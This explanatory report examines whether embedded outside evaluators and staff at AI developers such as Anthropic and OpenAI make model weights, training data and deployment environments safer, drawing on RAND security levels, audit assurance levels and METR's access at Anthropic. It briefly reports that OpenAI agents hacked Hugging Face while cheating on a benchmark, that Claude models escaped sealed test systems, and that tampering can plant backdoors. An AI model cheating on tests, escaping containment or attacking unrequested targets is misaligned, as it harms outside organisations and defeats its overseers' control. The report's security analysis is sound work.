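# Insider presence and security outcomes at AI developers

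## Who is placed inside AI developers, and what there is to protect

AI developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, hold assets that rivals, criminals and foreign governments would like to copy. They also run software that can break into other people's computers if the environment it runs in is badly built. The companies' own employees have been responsible for guarding against both dangers. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to bring in outsiders to work alongside those employees, with access to many of the same internal systems, mainly so that someone independent could check how their models behave. But anyone who works inside a company also affects its security. The question here is whether people placed inside an AI developer, either outsiders or its own staff, make its models, data and systems harder to steal, tamper with or expose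 by accident.

### How the question became practical

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that this was necessary because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that act through software tools) had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He calls this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident; Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. The first of his three proposed steps was to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access at each leading developer. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both the training process and the finished model. He pointed to banking, where regulators' staff sometimes sit among a bank's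 employees, and committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for anyone else.

Events then moved quickly:

- 12 September: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that employee-like access for independent evaluators was a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.
- 18 September: Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator.
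- 29 September: President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 15 October: with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) the company made public that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work with employee-like access.
- 16 November: OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, the subject of ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

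Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the Accord is voluntary. In it, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the whole arrangement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote more bluntly that the companies were to police themselves. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. Unless legislators adopt that proposal, each developer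 picks its own evaluators and negotiates with them over what they may see.

### The assets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are very expensive to produce, but they are stored as files, and whoever copies the files can run the model. The thief also escapes the filters and usage monitoring on the developer's servers, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Tampering is a separate danger. Someone who alters the weights, or the training that produces them, could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave in circumstances the attacker chooses. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that testing a model only through its answers has proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, so a company could run a tampered model for some time without knowing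 it. Accidental exposure, for example through a storage server open to the internet, has the same effect as theft if someone else finds the files before the company does.

Training data is the text, images, code and human-written examples that a model learns from. Charnock and colleagues point out that a rival who obtained a detailed account of how a developer selects and filters this material could replicate the method. Some of the data is itself hazardous. Developers keep collections of hostile prompts to teach their models to refuse them, and an attacker could use the same collections to design better attacks. Anyone who tampers with the data before training also changes the resulting model, without touching the weights.

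Algorithmic insights are methods worth stealing, such as a model's design, its training recipe, and tricks that save computing power. They matter a great deal to anyone who admits visitors, because an insight may fit into a sentence that a person can memorize and carry out of the building. Weights are harder to take because they are very large files, and moving them out of a company takes time and network traffic that someone may notice. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who review several companies could pass on algorithmic insights without meaning to. Anthropic shares this worry and withholds its models' architecture (their internal design) from the METR team because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

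The deployment environment consists of the servers, tools, permissions and networks in which a model runs, for customers or inside the company. An intruder there can steal login credentials and customer records, switch off monitoring, or give a model permissions that nobody approved. A deployment environment also has to keep the model in, as does an evaluation environment, the supposedly isolated system in which a company tests a model. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported containment failures in 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, and that Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test systems and into the real systems of outside organisations. No outside intruder caused either failure, so measures that only keep intruders out would not have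 prevented them.

### The people

Most people who can reach these assets are ordinary employees. They include the developer's security staff, whose job is to protect the assets by setting up accounts, watching the logs and responding to break-ins. Because this work requires broad permissions, security staff are also part of the insider threat. This is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or damages what they can reach, intentionally or by mistake.

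An embedded evaluator comes from an outside organisation and works inside a developer temporarily to assess it. METR's team of six at Anthropic is the clearest example so far. METR states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers have given it access and free tokens for using their models.

Commercial assessors can have financial ties to the company they assess. Anthropic pays Accenture for Faculty's work, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. Anthropic and Accenture had already set up a joint business group in December 2025. In an open letter that Tom's Guide describes, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. The letter is about independence, but commercial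 ties also matter for security. A big consultancy probably has more practice at keeping clients' secrets than a small nonprofit does, but it also has more employees, clients and systems through which a secret could leak.

Government staff could work inside AI developers, as supervisors do in banks, but none of the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced that autumn puts them there. Government testers have worked from outside, sometimes briefly. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Contractors, who are easier to overlook, are hired to produce training data or build tests, and they may hold accounts and files without any mandate to assess anything.

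### Degrees of access

The access a developer grants affects both what an evaluator can learn and what a dishonest or careless one could leak. Charnock and colleagues divide access to the model itself into three levels.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. The developer may also supply a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The evaluator sees none of the model's internals, which limits what the developer reveals but also weakens the evidence. Nobody can try every possible input, and the results depend on how skilfully the evaluator chooses queries.

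Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. The evaluator might see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next fragment of text, or some of its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. The evaluator may also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen data, to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. At this level the developer starts to give away design secrets, even unintentionally, because an analyst can use the probabilities to work out details such as the model's size.

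White-box access gives evaluators all the activations, the gradients (signals that show how a change in each weight would alter the output) and the classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs). It permits the most accurate evaluations but carries the largest security risk. Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that a determined person could use such access to recover internal parameters, perhaps even weights. However, the weight files stay on the developer's servers if the developer provides access through a programming interface or evaluators work on its premises.

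The paper combines these levels with different amounts of documentation to define access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. It also treats time as a variable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of two Claude models had about a week.

Employee-level access means access to internal systems, documents and staff roughly equal to that of an employee doing similar work. A white-box tester studies a model, while an embedded evaluator can also ask an engineer why she switched off a safeguard, read the incident report, and follow the decision for months afterwards. The advantages Anthropic lists include observing models as they develop in training and speaking directly with employees. Employee-level access is not a fourth, deeper level of access to the model, because METR's team at Anthropic may not see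 the architecture, parts of which a white-box tester could probably infer. For security, the breadth of access matters more than its depth, because examining a model's activations won't reveal shared passwords, excessive permissions or badly configured test systems. A person who reads the access list and talks to the engineers has some chance of finding them.

### How presence could help, and how it could harm

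The most direct benefit of placing outside evaluators inside a developer is that they can discover security flaws. For example, an evaluator using an internal system for other work might notice that it allows connections it should block and tell the responsible engineer, who then closes the gap. Outsiders are more likely to notice such flaws because they bring different methods and have not grown used to the company's habits. But the benefit is lost if the evaluator lacks the training to recognise the flaw, or if nobody at the company has a duty to repair it.

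Presence may also deter carelessness, since employees who expect a stranger to read the logs might take fewer shortcuts. This is the most speculative of the supposed benefits, because there is no record of the shortcuts people decide not to take.

Embedded evaluators could also check a developer's claims. If a developer states that only a handful of people can reach its weights, an embedded evaluator could compare that statement with the list of accounts, while an outsider could only decide whether to believe it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. He also concedes that there is reason to want such checks, because although Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include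 and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Charnock and colleagues list the rules on employees' access among the things a developer could disclose to evaluators, so such a check would fit their framework.

Finally, if evaluators are allowed to tell the public or the company's board about an incident, managers have one more reason to fix the cause. How strong that reason is depends on who controls publication. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

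Every evaluator needs an account, and an attacker who steals the password can see whatever the evaluator can see. The evaluator's devices and home organisation also become targets. METR disclosed two near-misses in its own systems in *Update on Security at METR* (2026). Thieves took a key for using public models in March 2026, and attackers probed its infrastructure in May. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information. Knowledge is harder to control than accounts or laptops, because a company cannot make a departing evaluator forget how its defences work. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could deliberately misuse access, for example by getting help with a cyberattack from a model that lacks its safety training. They also note that somebody has to supervise the evaluators, and people with the right experience may not have time.

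The same paper argues that companies can probably manage these risks. It recommends accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened which file, screening of personnel, rooms for reading documents on site, and "least privilege", the rule that people get only the access their role requires. The argument rests largely on practice in other industries, and experience with embedded evaluators at AI developers is only weeks old. Least privilege also works best when the company knows in advance what access a person will need, but embedded evaluators are there to follow leads that nobody anticipated. A developer can therefore get the full benefit of embedding them only by relaxing the rule and accepting more risk.

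### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that having evaluators inside a developer improves its security, because the developer finds and repairs weaknesses it would otherwise have missed or left alone. Amodei leans this way, although he has safety practices in general in mind, and so do some security practitioners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Darin Fredde of Ridge Security praises the fresh eyes of independent evaluators, and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the METR arrangement the best news of his week. Neither offers evidence about theft or tampering.

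The opposite hypothesis is that insider presence adds risk, and that leaks and break-ins will come through evaluators' accounts, their machines and what they remember. Hardly anyone argues for this outright, but developers act as if it were partly true. Anthropic hides its architecture from METR, which it would have no reason to do if it thought visitors were harmless. Charnock and colleagues accept the risk and judge it manageable.

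It is also possible that presence changes only what outsiders believe, with reports raising their confidence while the weights remain as easy to steal as before. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs comes close to this view in the same Global Security Mag article. He argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory, and that although they will find real problems where they have time to look, the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He would still rather have them there than not. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* mentions other, unnamed critics who see the same conflicts of interest as in private accounting and want state regulation.

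These hypotheses are compatible with one another. Evaluators might well make test environments safer, make trade secrets less safe, and leave the protection of weights unchanged. Asking how insider presence affects each asset therefore makes more sense than looking for a single overall verdict.

### What the evaluators are there to examine

By mid-November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had between them published what seven evaluators' mandates cover. The table draws on Reuters, Anthropic and ITPro. METR appears twice because it works with both companies.

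| Evaluator | Developer | Published subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Adversarial testing, alignment (whether models behave as intended), model safeguards |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
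| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models during training, for debugging and alignment |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |

None of the seven mentions protecting weights or training data from theft, though three come close. METR's brief at Anthropic is broad enough to cover a security breach, if one occurred and the team chose to examine it. Apollo's and METR's work at OpenAI is relevant to whether the company would notice a model misbehaving from the inside, which is a security problem, but a different one from theft by a person. These are public summaries, and the contracts may contain more.

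METR's published reviews of Anthropic's August risk report follow the same pattern. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was conducted under older terms, without the new access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), which covers AI speeding up AI research, drew on extensive non-public data.

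In the wording of the White House Accord that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces, the companies promise to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models in areas such as cybersecurity, and to ensure that the models do not hack other systems. This promise covers what a model might do to others and does not mention theft from the companies. Amodei favours stronger protection against model theft, but The Indian Express reports this as part of his argument about competition with China.

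Meanwhile, OpenAI gives its evaluators access to model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. Evaluators with access to a checkpoint may be able to query it without having the file. Even so, the access adds exposure, whatever they are studying. Because their work is on something other than security, any gain in the security of weights and data would be a by-product.

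## How the security of an AI developer is measured

If evaluators make weights and data safer only as a by-product of other work, the change will be small and easy to miss, so a good measure of security matters, but no single instrument provides one. One scale measures how strong an attacker a developer's defences would stop, and another measures how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Both rest on a mixture of certificates, exercises and incident records, which often disagree.

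### RAND's five levels

Most people who discuss the subject use a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines what it would take to stop different attackers from stealing a model's weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by their people, time and money. They listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. Many are technical, such as exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribing an employee, planting a job candidate or breaking in with weapons.

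The experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, against an average technology company with ordinary defences. RAND used the estimates to help decide which defences belong to which level. A defence against a vector first appears at the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use that vector, which RAND took to mean a score above 1. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably feasible only for states, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them.

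The table gives RAND's attacker classes and a few of the controls it lists for each level. The levels are cumulative.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Example controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | No weights on local devices; mandatory external security reviews |
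| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; staged attempts to steal the weights |
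| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

RAND's security levels do not address insider threats until SL3, although RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A company can therefore fully meet the SL2 benchmark and still have little protection against a dishonest employee. SL3 reduces this risk mainly by cutting the number of people with access to the weights and making the remaining access hard to abuse.

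Embedded evaluators are hard to place in this scheme. RAND's list of human-intelligence attacks includes "organizationally approved access", which would seem to describe an evaluator's account, and its SL4 controls include preventing third-party access. On a strict reading, a developer that gives visitors access to its weights moves away from SL4. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have such access. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought a number that small was unnecessary or unworkable. An evaluator who reads documents and interviews staff but has no access to the weights doesn't add to that number.

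A security level describes how well a developer defends the weakest route to its model weights, not how well it defends them on average. RAND stresses that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, and that a thief can still take the weights from a forgotten, badly guarded copy however well the company protects the original. A high level is therefore much easier to disprove than to prove, because a single open route refutes it, while an assessor has to check every route to confirm it.

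The scale also covers only theft of the weights. RAND acknowledges that tampering, training data and misuse of legitimate access matter, but leaves them out of its analysis. A developer that protects its weights well could let an AI agent escape from a test environment, as happened in the Hugging Face incident, and keep the same security level.

The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details of SL3. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that SL3 would already stop every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND presents the lists as guidance for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime, and said in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5.

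### Protecting ideas, and planning for hostile states

RAND has since applied the same method to algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights. These include elicitation (drawing a secret out of someone in conversation), shoulder surfing (reading someone's screen) and the risk from former employees. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit several vectors, including former employees, exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, because these rely on the defender's mistakes and need little skill. They ranked human intelligence as the most serious category of threat.

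Insights need separate treatment because they are much smaller than model weights. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the developer caps outgoing traffic from the weight servers at one megabyte per second. A thief would need about 23 days of uninterrupted copying, which gives the security team time to notice. The same cap would not protect a training trick that fits into three sentences. Even for weights, RAND's experts disagreed about how well such caps work and what they cost.

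The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same attacker classes as the scale for weights. Each level includes the controls from the corresponding weight level and adds more, chiefly compartmentalisation (dividing information so that few people know all of it). ISL3 introduces formal data classification and separated networks. For ISL4 and ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues envisage shielded rooms, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, some of which may need government help. They accept that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

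It is hard to divide access into compartments and still give embedded evaluators the freedom they need to follow leads. Anthropic refused to show METR its models' architecture but left many other compartments open.

The most detailed work on the top level comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that brings together security staff from AI developers, data centre operators and government specialists. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's preliminary draft, published in March. It adds requirements to a catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency, and groups them into ten families, from access control to supply chain risk. The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that developers could have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

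In this design, the weights are kept in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should prevent theft of the weights even if every other defence fails, and larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. Sensitive operations on the weights require two authorised people. Only staff with the highest of five clearance grades may enter protected areas unescorted, and there must always be two of them. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one grade lower, needs a constant escort, and the company logs what they do. An outside evaluator could still work under these rules, but with much less freedom than an employee.

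The draft goes beyond RAND's original subject, theft, to cover tampering and availability as well. It also treats a misaligned AI model as a form of insider threat, but leaves specific defences against one to later versions. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough or only a government can. The acknowledgements include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, but do not imply endorsement. For now the standard is a plan for what to build, and no developer claims to meet it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading developers does not reach SL5.

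### Where the developers stand

Two public estimates place the leading developers on RAND's scale, and both are personal judgments. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most of them were at the end of SL2 and on the way to a solid SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones might have started on parts of SL4, while some were much further behind. She said this was her own estimate and that such information "is of course not publicly stated anywhere". As co-leader of the Task Force, she deals with the companies' security staff, so she probably knows more than most outsiders. But she did not give levels for named companies or explain how she reached her estimate.

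A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* (Bearman, 2026) described the companies' security as "broadly equivalent" to SL3, also without giving a method. The article appeared in *The Attack Surface*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's newsletter on AI security. A footnote mentions two Anthropic measures that point towards SL4, citing the company's own risk report of February 2026. One allows only approved programs to run. The other limits outgoing traffic through the network, although SL4 requires the limit to be in hardware.

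Bearman also argues in the same article that a run of lapses at Anthropic, including a breach through a contractor's access, shows "a low baseline security posture". This is hard to reconcile with the article's estimate, because SL3 expects suppliers to be as secure as the company itself. He may mean only that the companies have most SL3 controls in place, not that those controls would stop an SL3 attacker.

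The two estimates don't establish a trend, because they differ by less than one level, come from different people and weren't based on a shared checklist. Both authors want stronger security, so neither had an obvious reason to rate the companies too highly, but outsiders can't check their figures.

Developers also write their own security standards, which can differ from RAND's in the insiders they cover. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic designed the standard for its most capable models to resist criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees. The standard excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. Sophisticated insiders included people who had standing access to the systems that process weights or could request access. These employees have the best opportunity to steal a model, and RAND's SL3 attackers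 include insiders with such access. A developer could therefore have met its own standard and fallen short of SL3.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches, or is likely to reach, the capability level it calls Critical. This applies even to models it never releases. Bearman approves of the principle but finds the details vague or missing, so an outsider cannot tell which additional attackers those safeguards should stop. He also notes that some internal models, including versions from which researchers have removed the safeguards, may never go through the tests that would trigger stronger protection.

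### How much confidence an audit deserves

A claim to be at SL3 might come from a press release, a two-week review or several years of inspection. To distinguish these cases, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company's safety and security practices, whether the conclusion is good or bad. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now evaluate Anthropic or OpenAI, so the levels could be used to grade the work of some of the people who devised them.

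| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the audit would still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several model versions; mostly the company's own statements about its practices | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of model internals; records of decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
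| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word. An AAL-2 auditor starts from the company's documents but bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she gathers herself. She might reproduce some of the developer's internal tests, or compare the written rules for releasing a model with what staff say happened. She still assumes that the areas she sampled are typical and nobody is deceiving her. An AAL-3 auditor drops most of that trust and must not take payment from the company she audits. AAL-4 is for situations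 such as a treaty between rival states, where the auditor must assume that someone with ample resources is trying to cheat.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They described AAL-3 as very difficult at the time and AAL-4 as infeasible, but thought both might become achievable in 2027 if serious investment began soon. The cost figures, like these timelines, are loose estimates.

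Strong security and strong assurance can each exist without the other. A developer may have excellent defences that no outsider has examined, which leaves the public with no good reason to believe in its security. An auditor may also spend a year inside a company and establish beyond reasonable doubt that its safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues note this possibility explicitly, though they expect it to be less common in published reports, because companies usually get the chance to fix problems before publication. Those fixes are also the main way an audit can improve security.

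An audit can mislead even when every statement in it is true. A developer runs many systems, and the auditor may examine only the best protected ones. A company may protect the service its customers use with strong logins and careful monitoring while leaving the weight store or the internal code repositories exposed. An auditor who examined only the public side would describe it accurately but miss the more important systems. Audits can also go out of date. Access rules, tools and filters change constantly, so a finding that was correct in March may be wrong by April. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole and to withdraw conclusions automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

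An embedded evaluator who can read incident records and interview staff over several months has many of the inputs that AAL-2 requires. But the assurance covers only the questions the evaluator examined. A team that spends half a year on alignment and never looks at weight storage provides no assurance about weight storage, however good its access. If readers carry confidence over from one subject to the other, there is a real risk that the team's presence changes only what outsiders believe, as the third hypothesis proposes.

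### Controls, tests and outcomes

There are three kinds of evidence about an AI developer's security. Documented controls show what the company has set up or promised, tests show what happens when a friendly party attacks it, and outcomes show what has happened outside such tests.

The best-known evidence of a company's security controls is probably a SOC 2 report, in which an accountancy firm gives its opinion on the controls that protect customers' data. The more demanding version checks whether the controls operated over a period of months, so it is better evidence than a policy document. The report's main weakness is its scope, because the company describes its own controls and chooses which service the report covers, and the customer-facing service is the natural choice. The format does not require the auditor to assess whether ten skilled criminals with a million dollars could copy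 the model's weights. RAND's benchmarks are also lists of controls, and a company could have every control on the list but implement several of them badly.

Public promises are an even weaker measure of security. In 2023, AI companies began making voluntary commitments to the White House, including one on the security of unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept these commitments. The average score for weight security was 17%, and 11 of the 16 got zero.

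These figures are based only on what companies had publicly disclosed, so a developer with excellent defences would score zero if it disclosed nothing, while one with mediocre defences could score well by describing them at length. Withholding some details is prudent, since a detailed description of defences helps attackers. The study shows that outsiders had almost no information for checking most of these companies' promises about model weights. An embedded evaluator could check those promises without publishing the details.

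Tests measure security more directly. In a penetration test, hired specialists look for ways into a system. A red-team exercise is usually broader and imitates a particular attacker from first approach to theft. RAND's security levels include increasingly demanding tests. External reviews are mandatory at SL2. By SL3, the company should hire an elite outside team, give it substantial funding and access to designs and code, and have it act as an insider. At SL4, the company should also stage attempts to steal the weights. Nuclear plants go further and rehearse armed attacks.

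Test attacks are better at exposing weak security than at certifying strong security. A successful attack proves that a route exists, but a failed one is weaker evidence because the result depends on the testers' skill, time and permitted targets. Even ten failures in a row would leave considerable doubt. If each attempt had a 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). This calculation applies only to attackers as capable as the testers.

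Outcome measures record breaches, the time a company takes to detect them and the time it takes to repair the cause. Although the purpose of security is to prevent theft, these measures are not decisive, because the most serious breaches are rare and the best attackers leave few traces. A company with no recorded breaches may have had none or may have failed to notice them. RAND reports that most state-backed intrusion campaigns persist for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

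Time to detect has the same limitation, since a company can calculate it only for intrusions it has detected. Time to repair is more useful for judging evaluators because it applies to flaws as well as breaches, and flaws are common enough to count. However, managers can improve the figure by fixing easy problems first or by declaring a problem solved too early, so anyone who uses it should also record how serious each flaw was and whether somebody retested the repair.

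### One developer, several verdicts

An invented developer, Larkfield, shows how these measures can give different results. Its security team drew up a checklist of 50 controls from RAND's first three levels and has written policies for 45 of them. On paper, this score of 90% puts Larkfield close to SL3. It also holds a current SOC 2 report for its customer service. One policy requires the company to keep all copies of its weights on a guarded central system, but some months ago a research group copied a model to a separate cluster for an experiment, and nobody updated the records.

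Larkfield then hires testers, who attack from the internet for two weeks and do not reach the weights. Management is pleased, but the head of security asks for a second test that starts from an ordinary researcher's account. This time the testers find the copy on the research cluster in two days. Both results are accurate, since Larkfield can keep out a moderately skilled outsider for two weeks but cannot stop a curious employee from finding the weights.

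Larkfield's outcome record still looks excellent. In the past year, it has detected six minor intrusions, each after three hours, and it knows of no theft. Because of the insider exercise, it now installs proper logging on the research cluster. Investigators use the logs to discover that someone has been using a long-departed contractor's account for 210 days. The median detection time stays at three hours, but the average rises from three hours to about 30 days in the same week that Larkfield closes its most dangerous gap.

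By RAND's reasoning, Larkfield was never near SL3, because it did not meet even SL2, which already requires a company to monitor copies of its weights across the network. An auditor who documented the insider exercise and the old account could report this with considerable assurance, and the audit would then have verified that Larkfield was insecure.

Suppose an embedded evaluator had found the account while checking who had run an experiment. The company's records would show one more breach in the year she arrived than in the year before. Someone counting breaches would conclude that her presence had made Larkfield less secure, although without her the account might have stayed open for another 210 days.

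## METR at Anthropic: employee-level access

Since October 2026, six METR employees have worked at Anthropic with enough access to come across something like what Larkfield's fictional evaluator did. Anthropic gave them company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

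Risk assessment teams study what a model might do, while other people usually run the weight storage and watch for intruders. Access equal to a risk assessment team's may therefore not include the list of accounts that can reach the weights, or the alerts that security staff receive. A METR evaluator could ask a security engineer for both, but a company that compartmentalizes its information, as RAND recommends, would want the engineer to refuse most colleagues who asked.

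### What the exclusions mean for security

Of the three exclusions, architecture probably limits a security reviewer the least. A reviewer can discover a forgotten copy of a model on a research cluster without knowing how the model is built. But estimating how long a thief would need to copy the weights becomes harder, because the answer depends on the size of the files, which a reviewer may not be able to work out without the design. Inspecting the weights for signs of tampering also requires knowing how they are arranged.

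The exclusion of customer data matters more for the deployment environment. Evaluators could check who has permission to open a customer database without opening it. But they could not trace an intruder through customer records, or read the traffic of an account that someone is using to extract a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Training data is not on the list of exclusions, so METR could in principle look at how Anthropic guards it, except for any part that comes from customers.

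Legal privilege could keep METR from seeing the most candid and useful evidence about past breaches. After a serious break-in, companies often hire forensic investigators through their lawyers, partly to keep the investigators' report out of court. Privilege generally protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so METR could still examine logs and interview engineers. But it would have to reconstruct what the investigators already knew, with only six people.

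None of these rules explicitly prohibits METR from examining how weights are protected. If METR never does so, the more likely reasons are that its assignment is to examine other things and that it has too little time.

### Three tiers of access

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, which Reuters described when the company announced them.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
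|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly defined investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information than in the first tier | Without approval, but Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public | None named |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. According to Infobae, Anthropic believes that evaluators of advanced models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish their observations without prior restrictions. A first-tier evaluator lacks that freedom because Anthropic can block its report.

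Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then tell the public that Anthropic required removals, describe them in general terms, and say whether it thinks they were justified, but it may not reveal the removed information. If METR objected to a removal, readers would learn of the disagreement but could not judge who was right.

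METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is an early example of heavy redaction. It examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

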